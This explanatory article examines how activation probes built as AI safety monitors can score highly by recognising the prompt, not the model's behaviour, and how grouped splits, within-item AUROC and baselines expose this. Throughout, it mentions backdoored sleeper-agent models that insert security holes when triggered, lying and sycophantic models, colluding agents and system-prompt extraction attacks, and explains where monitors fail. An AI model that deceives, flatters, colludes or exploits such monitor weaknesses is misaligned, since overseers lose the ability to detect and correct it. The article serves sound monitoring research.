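# Item identity leakage: when activation probes read the prompt instead of the model's behaviour

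## What does it mean for a probe to read the prompt instead of the behaviour?

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a language model's behaviour from the model's internal state, such as whether it is about to refuse a request or whether it is lying. Researchers first used probes to study what models represent about language. AI developers and safety researchers now build them as monitors and often report very high scores.

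Some prompts produce a given behaviour far more often than others, so a probe that recognises the prompt can score well even if it carries no information about what the model did in response. This problem is called item identity leakage, where an item is whatever several rows of data share, usually a question, a prompt or a scenario.

### How researchers build and score a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, from which the later layers work out what comes next. These vectors are the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the usual recipe: pick one layer, in their case from the middle of the model, record the vector x at each token, and fit a function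 from those vectors to a yes-or-no label. In a linear probe the function is a weighted sum:

score = w · x + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far x lies along it.

The simplest way to find w is the difference of means. Anthropic used it on "sleeper agents", models that the company had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The procedure has four steps:

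1. Run texts with known labels through the model and store the activation at the last token of each.
2. Average the activations of the positive texts, average those of the negative texts, and subtract. The result is w.
3. Run new prompts through the model and store their last-token activations.
4. Project each of these onto w and use the result as the score.

A probe built from only two texts almost perfectly identified the prompts that triggered the misbehaviour. Each text contained a question to the model about whether it was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe was the difference between the model's activations on the two texts.

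Logistic regression is the common alternative. It converts the score into a probability p between 0 and 1, then adjusts w and b to minimise a penalty of −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. It will use any direction that separates the training rows, including one that encodes which question is present. The difference of means is less flexible, but it also picks up every feature that differs on average between the two classes, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

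Researchers usually report the result as AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Three positives and four negatives make twelve positive-negative pairs; if the positive scores higher in nine of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means negatives tend to score above positives.

Which token the probe reads also matters. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the last token with the mean over all tokens, the maximum, and weighted averages whose weights depend on the activations. They found that the last token consistently performed poorly for their task. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe reads only the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Because the model processes text from left to right, the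 activation at that token depends only on the prompt. A probe that reads it can predict an answer but can't distinguish between two answers to the same prompt. A probe that reads the answer's tokens also has information about the answer, though the activations there still carry plenty of information about the prompt.

### Why safety researchers want probes

One example of deception is Anthropic's main sleeper agent, which writes ordinary code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives 2024. The two versions look much alike, and a reader needs to know about a particular kind of database attack to spot the flaw, so a monitor that reads only the output could easily miss it. Researchers hope that a model can hardly deceive without representing something about the deception in its activations, where a probe could detect it.

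Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, raises a similar difficulty, because "you're right" reads the same whether it is an honest judgement or flattery. Probes for refusal are attractive more for their timing, since they might show whether the model will comply with a harmful request before it writes any harmful text. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, argues that safety increasingly depends on people being able to audit models before release and monitor them in use.

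Probes also need very little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that they use six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors of comparable accuracy. Google DeepMind has deployed probes for cyber misuse in Gemini. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a somewhat larger, recurrent probe that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test transcripts, against 72.7% for a language model reading the text, with the alarm set to flag at most 5% of benign validation transcripts. The practical case for probes is therefore strong, which makes it important to understand what their scores mean.

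### A running example

Suppose a researcher writes 100 questions, each of which includes the user's mistaken opinion, and samples ten answers to each from a model. The ten answers differ because sampling is random. A grader marks every answer as sycophantic or not, which gives a data set of 1,000 rows. Each question is an item, each answer is a sample, and the grader's mark is the label.

The researcher might also run the same questions twice, once instructing the model to be candid and once instructing it to keep the user happy. The instruction, which changes while the item stays fixed, is the condition.

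Sampling ten answers per question is better than sampling one because a single answer may be atypical. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about prompting studies in general, where a single output per prompt confounds the prompt's effect with sampling noise. Repeated samples also show how well the question alone predicts the label. If the model flatters the user in nine answers out of ten on one question and in one out of ten on another, anyone who recognises the question can usually guess the label without reading the answer.

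### Three ways the prompt can supply the score

The most direct way for a probe to score well by reading the prompt is for the same items to appear in both training and test data. If the researcher shuffles all 1,000 rows and trains on 800 of them, practically every question has answers on both sides of the split. The probe can learn from the training rows that question 17 usually draws flattery, which then raises its score on the held-back answers to question 17. To prevent this, researchers keep all the rows of an item on one side of the split. Kramár and colleagues share no prompts between their training, validation and test sets, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) splits the data for its trained probes by prompt, 536 for training and 264 for testing.

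Holding out whole questions doesn't control for properties that many questions share. If the model flatters people about their poems and corrects them about arithmetic, a probe that detects poetry will do well on questions it wasn't trained on. Difficulty, length and format can also correlate with behaviour in this way. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes a test set that several groups use to measure whether models recognise an evaluation. Its "testing" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its "deployment" items are real user requests, so a probe can largely separate them by format alone. McKenzie and colleagues had a similar problem when generating training data. Their first examples of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations relied too heavily on particular words, and they later filtered out samples whose labels could be guessed from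 words like "minor" or "trivial".

The label can also come from the instruction itself. Deception researchers can seldom wait for a model to lie unprompted, so they tell it to lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data for deception probes consists of the same statement produced under honest and deceptive instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses 57 pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and one of the honest prompts tells the model that it is "an AI designed to be fundamentally truthful". In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that the system prompt alone perfectly predicts the truth label in their own data, in which a model answers either as a helpful assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

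In the running example, this happens if the researcher labels every answer under the "keep the user happy" instruction as sycophantic and every answer under the candid one as not. Each question then occurs equally often with either label, so recognising the question doesn't help the probe. But the wording of the instruction still reveals every label, even on held-out questions. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this by placing the true answer and the false answer after the same character prompt, so the prompt contains no information about which answer is true.

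### Predicting a behaviour and reading a state

Whether it matters that a probe reads the prompt depends on what the researcher claims. The researcher may claim that the probe predicts a behaviour or, more strongly, that it reads an internal state behind the behaviour, such as an intention to deceive or a decision to refuse. Some uses of probes require neither claim. For example, the Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues are designed to classify harmful requests, so they are supposed to read the prompt.

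When training and test data share items, a probe's test accuracy may not show that it can predict anything on new items. A probe that has memorised 100 questions is no use on the 101st, and if it can't predict new cases, nothing supports the claim that it detects a state of the model.

A property that correlates with the label does less damage to prediction. If models really do flatter people about their poems, a poetry detector will predict flattery for as long as users bring the same mix of questions. It fails when someone applies it only to poems, or when the association reverses. *The Geometry of Lies* cites several cases in which probes gave reversed answers after a correlate's relationship to the label reversed. Even when the detector predicts well, it doesn't support a claim about the model's state, because it detects the topic of the question and not what the model was doing.

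Labels that come from an instruction undermine both claims, in different ways. If nobody checks the model's answers, the labels only record what the model was told to do, and the probe's score is not evidence about behaviour. If someone does check the answers, the labels are correct, but the instruction predicts them as well as any internal state could. That instruction is absent in ordinary use, since users who receive a lie have not usually asked for one.

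Anthropic's sleeper agents show how hard it is to infer that a probe reads a model's internal state just because it predicts the model's behaviour. The model was trained to misbehave only on coding questions that mention 2024. Anthropic's probe separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts when they were about coding and hardly separated them otherwise. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represents whether it will misbehave and not just the year. The same method found nothing in a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training, although the prompts were the same. That is decent evidence that the probe doesn't merely pick up the wording. But because of how the model was trained, "a coding question that mentions 2024" fits the labels exactly as well as "about to misbehave". This problem is label aliasing, where two candidate labels agree on all the data, so the data can't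 be used to tell which one the probe learned. Anthropic also acknowledges that its way of inserting the trigger may have made the signal unusually easy to find.

A probe that reads the prompt is weak evidence for an internal state, but it isn't evidence against one either. Noël describes his findings as results about a measuring method, and they leave open whether models represent being tested.

### Where the problem comes from

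Psychologists had a version of this argument in 1973, when Herbert Clark published *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, a critique of how his colleagues did statistics on words and sentences. They treated the people in an experiment as a sample from a larger population, but treated the handful of words they had chosen as if they were the whole language. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the mistake with two titles for the same imaginary brain study. In the first, a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but six words cannot support a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

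*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the statistical problem with a pet-food company that compares two recipes. The company records two meals a day for 28 days, which gives 56 measurements, but they come from only seven cats. Each cat has its own appetite and tastes, so the 56 measurements carry much less information than 56 independent observations would. The same is true of the 1,000 answers in the running example, which come from only 100 questions.

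Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. At the time, researchers were training probes to recover grammar from language models, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb, and were getting accuracies above 97%. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe again on these tags. A probe can predict them only by recognising the word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random tags.

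A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, so it was more selective but had still memorised a great deal. Hewitt and Liang also noted that accuracy on the random task has a ceiling, because a probe can only guess the tag of a word that did not appear in the training data.

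The same test works on the running example, with questions in place of words. A coin toss assigns a label to each of the 100 questions, all ten answers to a question share its label, and the probe is trained on the shuffled rows. If it scores well above 0.5 on the held-back rows, it is recognising questions, because nothing else predicts these labels.

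## How can a probe score well while knowing nothing about the behaviour?

A probe can learn labels assigned by coin toss because every activation contains some information about the question that produced it. By writing the activation as a sum, we can work out when this information can be mistaken for a signal of the behaviour.

### An activation as a sum of parts

Take answer j to question i in the running example, and suppose the researcher records one activation vector for it, say the average over the answer's tokens. A simple model of that vector is

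xᵢⱼ = m + uᵢ + yᵢⱼ d + eᵢⱼ

- m is the overall mean, the average of all 1,000 activation vectors.
- uᵢ is the item effect, the shift that question i causes whatever the answer. It reflects the question's topic, length and wording.
- yᵢⱼ is the label, coded as ½ for a sycophantic answer and −½ for any other.
- d is the behaviour effect, the full shift from a non-sycophantic to a sycophantic answer.
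- eᵢⱼ is noise, meaning whatever else distinguishes this answer from the model's other answers to the same question.

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 questions are about the user's poems and 50 are about arithmetic. The model flatters the user in nine of its ten answers to each poetry question and in one of its ten answers to each arithmetic question. This gives 500 sycophantic answers, 450 of them about poems, and 500 non-sycophantic answers, 450 of them about arithmetic.

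Let P be the average item effect of the poetry questions and A that of the arithmetic questions. Among the sycophantic answers the item effects average 0.9P + 0.1A, and among the others 0.1P + 0.9A. Subtracting one average activation from the other gives the difference-of-means probe:

w = d + 0.8 (P − A) + leftover noise

If d is zero, so that the activations contain nothing about sycophancy, the researcher still gets a direction. It runs from arithmetic to poetry.

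*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum of an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise. It states that a difference of means recovers a concept's own direction under the assumption that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate that direction. Sycophancy in the running example violates this assumption because it is correlated with poetry.

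Real activations may not add up this neatly. Flattery might shift them one way on a poem and another way on an arithmetic problem. But a model that allowed for this would have more unknowns to estimate from the same data, which would make it harder to separate the behaviour from the item.

### What the data cannot separate

Suppose the model flatters the user in all ten answers to every poetry question and in none of the answers about arithmetic. The label then depends only on the question, and the model becomes

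xᵢⱼ = m + (uᵢ + yᵢ d) + eᵢⱼ

Only the sum in brackets can be estimated, because adding any vector c to d and subtracting yᵢ c from every uᵢ leaves every activation unchanged. Setting c = −d gives an account that fits exactly as well, but in which sycophancy has no effect.

Assigning the labels to questions at random would separate d from the item effects, because the item effects would roughly average out between the two groups. Random assignment is possible when the label is an instruction the researcher gives the model, but not when the label records something the model did without being instructed to.

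Fel and colleagues show how this can hurt a vision model's accuracy. They built a training set in which every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so a model can fit the labels using either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. Several of their methods raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, but these used extra images of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The methods compared the two images of each bird to find the direction of the background in the activations, then penalised the model during training for relying on it.

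An instruction that sets the label creates the same difficulty inside each question. Let c now stand for the effect of the instruction's wording. The candid and the flattering instruction both occur with every question, so

xᵢⱼ = m + uᵢ + yᵢⱼ (d + c) + eᵢⱼ

Comparing answers to the same question removes uᵢ, but c and d still appear only as a sum, so a probe can get a perfect score from c alone.

A probe can easily detect which condition an input came from. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) had a language model break biographies into single claims. The biographies came in two versions, one with vague wording and one with an altered year, each with its own instruction. A probe trained to tell which version a claim came from reached an AUROC of 1.00 at every layer tested, on people who were not in its training data.

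Yen also tested how well random directions separated cases where the model restored the original year from cases where it copied the altered one, across 170 claims. At the last layer, 95% of the random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91, so an AUROC of 0.9 may mean very little on a small, highly structured data set like this one. Yen suspects that a few high-variance directions separate such data whatever the contrast is, but did not test this.

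### Why memorising is easy in high dimensions

Represent each of the 100 questions by a single vector xᵢ and pick a target tᵢ for it, +1 or −1. To hit every target, the probe's weights must satisfy

w · xᵢ = tᵢ for i = 1, …, 100

Fitting the probe to the 100 questions means solving 100 equations in several thousand unknowns. If the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists whatever the targets are, so the probe can fit any of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways of labelling the questions, including labels set by coin toss.

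Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how far this goes. His theorem, which *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) reviews, counts the labellings of N points in D dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate:

C(N, D) = 2 × the sum of "N − 1 choose k" over k = 0, …, D − 1

A probe on D-dimensional activations can fit all 2ᴺ labellings of N questions when N is no larger than D, and exactly half of them when N is 2D. With 2,048-dimensional activations, it could fit any labelling of 2,048 questions and half of all labellings of 4,096.

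The theorem requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any D or fewer of them are linearly independent. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) objects that structured data often violate it, for example when the points lie on two lower-dimensional planes, and that fewer labellings are then separable. Activations from prompts written to a template may well violate it too. But 100 questions need only 100 independent directions out of thousands, so the objection matters more for data sets with thousands of items.

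Fitting the training data is harmless if the test questions are new, because weights fitted to arbitrary labels predict nothing about new questions. It becomes a problem when rows from the same question are in both the training and test sets, because those rows share uᵢ. If the probe reads the last token of the prompt, the ten activations for a question are identical, so each test row has exactly the same activation as a training row.

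The same problem arises in medicine when classifiers learn to diagnose a disease from many recordings per person. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) called it "identity confounding" in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, and their test for it resembles the coin toss in the running example. They shuffle the diagnoses between people, give all of a person's recordings the same shuffled diagnosis, retrain the classifier, and repeat this many times. If recordings of the same person are on both sides of the train-test split, the classifier can score well above 0.5 on the shuffled diagnoses, and the median score measures how much it gains from recognising people. If the split keeps each person on one side, the shuffled scores centre on 0.5.

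Shuffling the diagnoses can also distinguish memorising from a shortage of training data, which comparing the two splits can't do. Little and colleagues had argued that a lower score on held-out people may not reveal memorising, because people differ so much that the classifier may have been trained on too few of them to learn the disease. Shuffled diagnoses contain no information about the disease, so a score that stays above 0.5 has to come from recognising people.

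### How a question's type alone reaches 0.90

A poetry detector also works on held-out questions. We can calculate its AUROC in the example above by scoring every answer to a poetry question 1 and every answer to an arithmetic question 0, without looking at the answers.

To find the AUROC, draw a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer at random and ask which scores higher. The sycophantic answer is about a poem with probability 0.9, and the other is about arithmetic with probability 0.9. Both hold in 0.81 of the pairs, and the score ranks these correctly. In 0.09 of the pairs both answers are about poems and in another 0.09 both are about arithmetic, so the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. In the remaining 0.01 the score ranks the pair the wrong way round. Therefore

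AUROC = 0.81 + ½ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.90

A probe that reads only the prompt gives every answer to a question the same score, so every pair of answers is tied and the within-item AUROC is 0.5. An AUROC of 0.90 would look respectable in a paper, since most of the earlier lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested on one of their data sets had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in real models. In six models, a probe distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with a peak AUROC above 0.70. But across prompts, its scores barely tracked a judge's rating of how far the model voiced an awareness of being tested, with an absolute correlation below 0.19 at every layer.

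### What the pooled score is made of

The usual AUROC pools all the answers, so it compares answers to different questions as well as answers to the same one. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, separate the two for credit-scoring models, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Sort the positive-negative pairs by the group i that the positive comes from and the group k that the negative comes from. With nᵢ⁺ positives in group i, nₖ⁻ negatives in group k, and N⁺ and N⁻ in total, the pooled figure is a weighted average:

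AUROC = Σᵢ Σₖ (nᵢ⁺ nₖ⁻ / N⁺ N⁻) × AUROCᵢₖ

The terms with i = k compare answers to the same question, and the others compare answers to different questions. In an example from Sudjianto and Liu with six rows in two groups, the pooled AUROC is 0.89, although the score does no better than guessing within one of the groups.

In the running example each question has nine answers of one kind and one of the other, which makes nine pairs. The 100 questions together supply 900 same-question pairs, out of 500 × 500 = 250,000. Hence

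pooled AUROC = 0.0036 × same-question AUROC + 0.9964 × different-question AUROC

The score based on question type has a same-question AUROC of 0.5 and a different-question AUROC of about 0.901. A probe that did equally well on different-question pairs but also ranked every same-question pair correctly would have a pooled AUROC of 0.902. If it ranked every same-question pair wrongly, its pooled AUROC would be 0.898. In all three cases, the pooled AUROC rounds to 0.90.

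The remedy is to report the same-question part separately, though studies average it differently. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which probes whether a model's attempt at a problem is correct, computes an AUROC for each problem and averages over the problems that have both passing and failing attempts. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) weights each group by its number of cases. Sudjianto and Liu's formula weights each group by its number of pairs, so a question with five answers of each kind would count for 25 pairs, while a question split nine to one would count for nine. In all three cases, a question whose answers all have the same label contributes nothing.

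### Why a leaky split can push a score below chance

Memorising items usually inflates a probe's score. It can also push the score well below chance when each item has two rows with opposite labels and the split puts one row in the training set and the other in the test set.

Suppose the training row of an item is positive and the probe gives it a score of +1, with positive scores meaning "positive". The partner in the test set shares the item effect and differs only by the behaviour effect and noise:

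score of the partner = 1 − w · d + noise

The partner's true label is negative, so, ignoring noise, the probe classifies it correctly only if w · d exceeds 1. If the probe got its training score from the item's identity, w · d is close to zero, so the partner also scores about +1 and is misclassified.

This happened in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), where a probe had to label single replies as preferred or rejected. The replies came in pairs from the same conversation, and a person had preferred one of each pair. Kirin first split the replies without regard to pairs, so 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. The probe was right 21.75% of the time. A probe that gave each of those replies its partner's label, which is always wrong, and guessed on the other 26% would have scored 13%. When Kirin kept both replies on the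 same side of the split, accuracy was 54.9%.

Kirin published the 21.75% as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, and later withdrew that finding. A second probe in the same study took the difference between the two replies as input, once in each order. Here the leak raised the probe's score, because test rows were exact negatives of training rows and had the opposite labels. The probe scored 84.5% with the leak and 61.5% in the corrected version.

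Yen had the same problem with pairs of conflicting and non-conflicting texts. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244 when the split could separate the two texts in a pair and 0.56 when it kept them together.

A score below chance doesn't prove that items have leaked, though. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) constructs a brain-imaging example with four runs, each of which measures conditions A and B once. The signal depends only on order, and is 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for whichever comes second. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two, so both conditions average 15.

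We now leave out a run in which A came first and train on the other three. A came first in only one of those, so its signal averages 16.7 while B's averages 13.3, and the classifier learns that A has the higher signal. In the left-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run we leave out, so the accuracy is 0%.

No run appears in both the training and test data here. The order was balanced over the whole data set, but holding out one run left the training data with more runs of the opposite order. Görgen and colleagues correct this by leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, which brings the accuracy to 50%. They warn that adding more runs is not a simple solution. A probe researcher who balances, say, the order of two answer options over all the questions should also balance it within each test set.

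### Why more data seldom helps

Sampling 100 answers per question instead of ten doesn't change the share of same-question pairs, which is still 0.36% (90,000 out of 25 million). If question i has n answers and produces the behaviour at rate pᵢ, it has n² pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) same-question pairs. The total number of pairs also grows with n², so the share does not depend on n.

Collecting more answers per item can even make it easier for the probe to recognise the item, because averaging over them reduces the noise around the item effect. The extra answers are useful once the researcher computes the within-item AUROC, which is then calculated from many more pairs.

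Adding questions limits memorising. Once the questions outnumber the dimensions by much more than two to one, a linear probe can fit only a tiny share of the possible labellings. With several thousand dimensions this takes a very large data set, whereas holding out whole questions works with 100 questions. Adding questions also doesn't stop the probe from detecting poetry. If the new ones are also half poems and half arithmetic, the term 0.8 (P − A) stays in the probe and is estimated more precisely. The share of same-question pairs also shrinks, to 0.036% with 1,000 questions. Adding questions of a different kind would help, such as poems on which the model is usually candid.

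The wording of an instruction is just as resistant, because c is the same for every question. Noël measured this for probes of evaluation awareness by putting the same tasks in 36 combinations of framings. A direction computed from a single task had a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction) with the direction from the full set of tasks, but directions from different combinations of framings had a similarity of 0.37.

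Noël also estimated how reliably such probe scores rank different models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability was 0.018 with one combination of framings and one set of tasks. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited framings to 0.541.

### Which check catches which problem

Three checks follow from the algebra, though none rules out every confound: holding out whole items, comparing answers within an item, and training a baseline classifier on the text, the length or anything else that might explain the score.

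| Where the score comes from | Held-out items | Within-item AUROC | Baseline classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same items are in the training and test data | Catches it | Catches it if items have answers with both labels | Catches it if it uses the same split |
| Many items share a property that goes with the label, such as topic | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if its input reveals the property |
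| The wording of an instruction sets the label | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if its input includes the instruction |

The baseline classifier can be used in the most cases, but its results are the least conclusive. If it matches the probe's score, the prompt was enough to produce that score, but the probe may still have used something else. Within-item comparison removes only what the answers to a question have in common, so if sycophantic answers tend to be longer, a probe that measures length will still pass.

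## What happens when the same item is in both the training and the test data?

Holding out whole items changes only how the researcher divides the data. A row-level split ignores which question an answer belongs to. If the running example is split into 800 answers for training and 200 for testing, about 89 of the 100 questions have answers in both sets, and the other 11 have all ten answers in the training set. Practically every test answer therefore belongs to a question that also appears in the training set.

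A grouped split prevents this:

1. Give every row an identifier for its item, such as the number of the question.
2. Shuffle the identifiers instead of the rows, and assign 80 questions to training and 20 to testing.
3. Put all ten answers to a question on the side its identifier went to.
4. List the identifiers on each side and count those that are on both lists. The count must be zero.

When they have little data, researchers often use cross-validation instead. They divide the questions into five groups, called folds. They train on four folds, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once.

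For step 2, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses a hash, a fixed function that turns an identifier into a number. Each item then stays in the same set, training or test, when the data set grows, whereas a new shuffle could move it to the other set without anyone noticing.

The grouping also affects the researcher's other calculations. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) fit the rescaling and compression of activations on the training folds only. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the companion paper to the preference study, Kirin computes confidence intervals by resampling questions instead of answers.

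A row-level split measures how well the probe does on new answers to old questions. Some statisticians object that a grouped split isn't always a valid substitute. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that ordinary cross-validation assumes a split made independently of the data. Splitting by identity violates this, so the training and test data may differ systematically. That is a fair warning about small data sets, but a monitor that will face new questions has to cope with such differences anyway.

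### What counts as an item

In many data sets, several things could count as the item, and the choice should depend on what will be new when the probe is in use. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) turned 500 medical exam questions into 4,000 texts, with a right and a wrong answer to each question in four writing styles. They treat the underlying medical fact as the item, so both answers to a question stay on the same side of the train/test split. Tong and colleagues group the questions in one benchmark by the person they are about and those in another by the passage they refer to.

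*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) groups the same data in several ways, each of which measures how well the probe works on a different kind of new data. The main grouping keeps all six answers to a prompt in one fold. Another also keeps identifiers in the same fold if they occur together, directly or through a chain of others, so that no identifier is in two folds. A third divides the identifiers into five blocks and tests on each block in turn.

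Holding out the wrong kind of item can hide a leak completely. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, built detectors for queries that try to make a model reveal its system prompt. Each example combines one of 212 system prompts with either a benign question or an attack based on one of 83 templates. One detector reads the probabilities that the model gave to the last 20 tokens of the input. These are not activations, but the same problem arises. For the model Gemma-4-E4B-it, the detector's AUROC was 0.998 on new combinations of prompts and attacks from the training data, 0.997 on new system prompts and 0.744 on new attack templates. A researcher who held out only system prompts would have missed the drop. The detector that Zhang and colleagues recommend adds a sentence announcing that the system prompt will be revealed and reads the model's probabilities for that sentence.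 Its AUROC was about 0.94 or higher on every split.

Even when a probe is tested on a condition it wasn't trained on, the test items may be the same as the training items. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) trained a probe on harmful and benign prompts in plain text and tested it on encoded versions of the same prompts. Because of this overlap, the AUROC of 0.985 was weaker evidence than it seemed that the model still represented the harm.

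Holding out half the prompts also halves the training data, which can itself lower the score. The study therefore scored each probe on encoded versions of both its training prompts and the held-out prompts, and repeated this for 200 random splits. Both scores come from the same probe, so the difference measures how much training on the same prompts raised the score.

If the training and test data share items, a leak is possible, but it may not have raised the score. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for breaches of written regulations and found that 68% of their test cases shared a rule with the training data. Restricting the test to unseen rules made almost no difference to the AUROC (0.962 and 0.956).

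### Kirin's corrected preference study

Kirin trained classifiers to tell which of two replies in a conversation a person had preferred. The language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs its layers four times for each token, and Kirin calls each pass a loop. The paper's first version reported three main results, all of which later changed.

| What Kirin trained | First version | Corrected | Main fault |
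|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the difference between the two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% | Rows from the same pair in training and test data |
| Linear probe on single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% | Rows from the same pair in training and test data |
| Small neural network that compares the replies | 95.2% | 64.7% | Preferred reply always first in the test |

The test rows of the first probe included exact negatives of its training rows. The probe has no constant term, so for any difference Δ between the activations of two replies

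w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ)

and a probe that has fitted Δ automatically gets −Δ right. Kirin had cited this symmetry as a safeguard, but it made the leak complete.

The order of the replies inflated the 95.2%, not shared items. Kirin randomised the order during training, but in the test the preferred reply always came first. A rerun of that test gave 94.9%, and putting the preferred reply second gave 19.2%. In 75.8% of pairs, the network chose the first reply in both orders. Averaging its scores over the two orders gives the corrected 64.7%.

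Kirin had checked for an order effect by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, and the scores moved in opposite directions as they should. But that check can't detect a constant bonus for the first reply.

Other settings also changed between versions, so the fall from 84.5% to 61.5% does not measure the effect of the leak alone. The second version kept pairs together but scored only 56.5%. It cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies differ, which made the two inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. The scoring rule counted these pairs as errors, along with 34 whose texts were identical to begin with. The third version cuts the beginning instead and gives half credit for ties. Its headline figure comes from the last loop, as in the first version, whereas the second version used all four loops. With all four, the third version scores 60.6%.

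The first version used only 1,000 test examples, and Kirin found no record of how it shortened conversations. Still, the truncation fault lowered the second version's score by only four to five points, so the leak probably explains most of the 23-point fall.

### How a leak affects the choice of layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and keep the layer with the best score on held-out data. If the same items appear in both the training and held-out data, that score also depends on how easily the probe can identify the item from each layer's activations.

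Yen trained probes to tell apart paired texts from NQ-Swap, a data set in which each question comes with one text that gives the right answer and another that gives a substitute. At layer 8, the probes' accuracy was 0.244 with the leak and 0.56 without it. Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split is not useful for choosing a layer.

Yen had earlier used the leaky split to choose layer 20. On the biographies with altered years, the layer 20 probe separated restored years from copied ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, against 0.98 for the layer 28 probe. However, fixing the split would not have led Yen to layer 28, because with both versions of each item on the same side of the split, accuracy on NQ-Swap averaged 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. A clean split makes the accuracy on NQ-Swap trustworthy, but the best layer for NQ-Swap may not be the best for another task.

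Using the test items to choose the layer also inflates the result, even if none of them is in the training data. Sadhu and colleagues avoid this by dividing their data into four parts, with no text in more than one part. They use 40% to fit the probe, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the alarm threshold and 20% for the final test.

### Probes for collusion, cheating and errors

A probe for collusion between AI agents scored slightly lower when tested on scenarios that were not in its training data. The data were 200 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half of which told the model to collude. When prompts from the same scenario could be in both the training and the test data, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66 at the nine layers tested. With one scenario held out at a time, it was between 0.55 and 0.60 at seven layers and about 0.62 at the other two.

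This is weak evidence of a leak. Each scenario has only two prompts of each kind, so scores vary widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The average over 50 scenarios therefore has a standard error of about 0.05, roughly the size of the largest drop. The two figures also measure different things, because the first compares prompts across scenarios and the second only within them.

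A large leak was unlikely because each scenario had two prompts of each kind, so recognising the scenario doesn't reveal the label. The probe could have gained only from details that recur in a scenario's collusion prompts, such as the name of the option the agent has to push. Even a high score would not have shown that the probe detects collusion, because the label records whether the model was told to collude, not whether it did.

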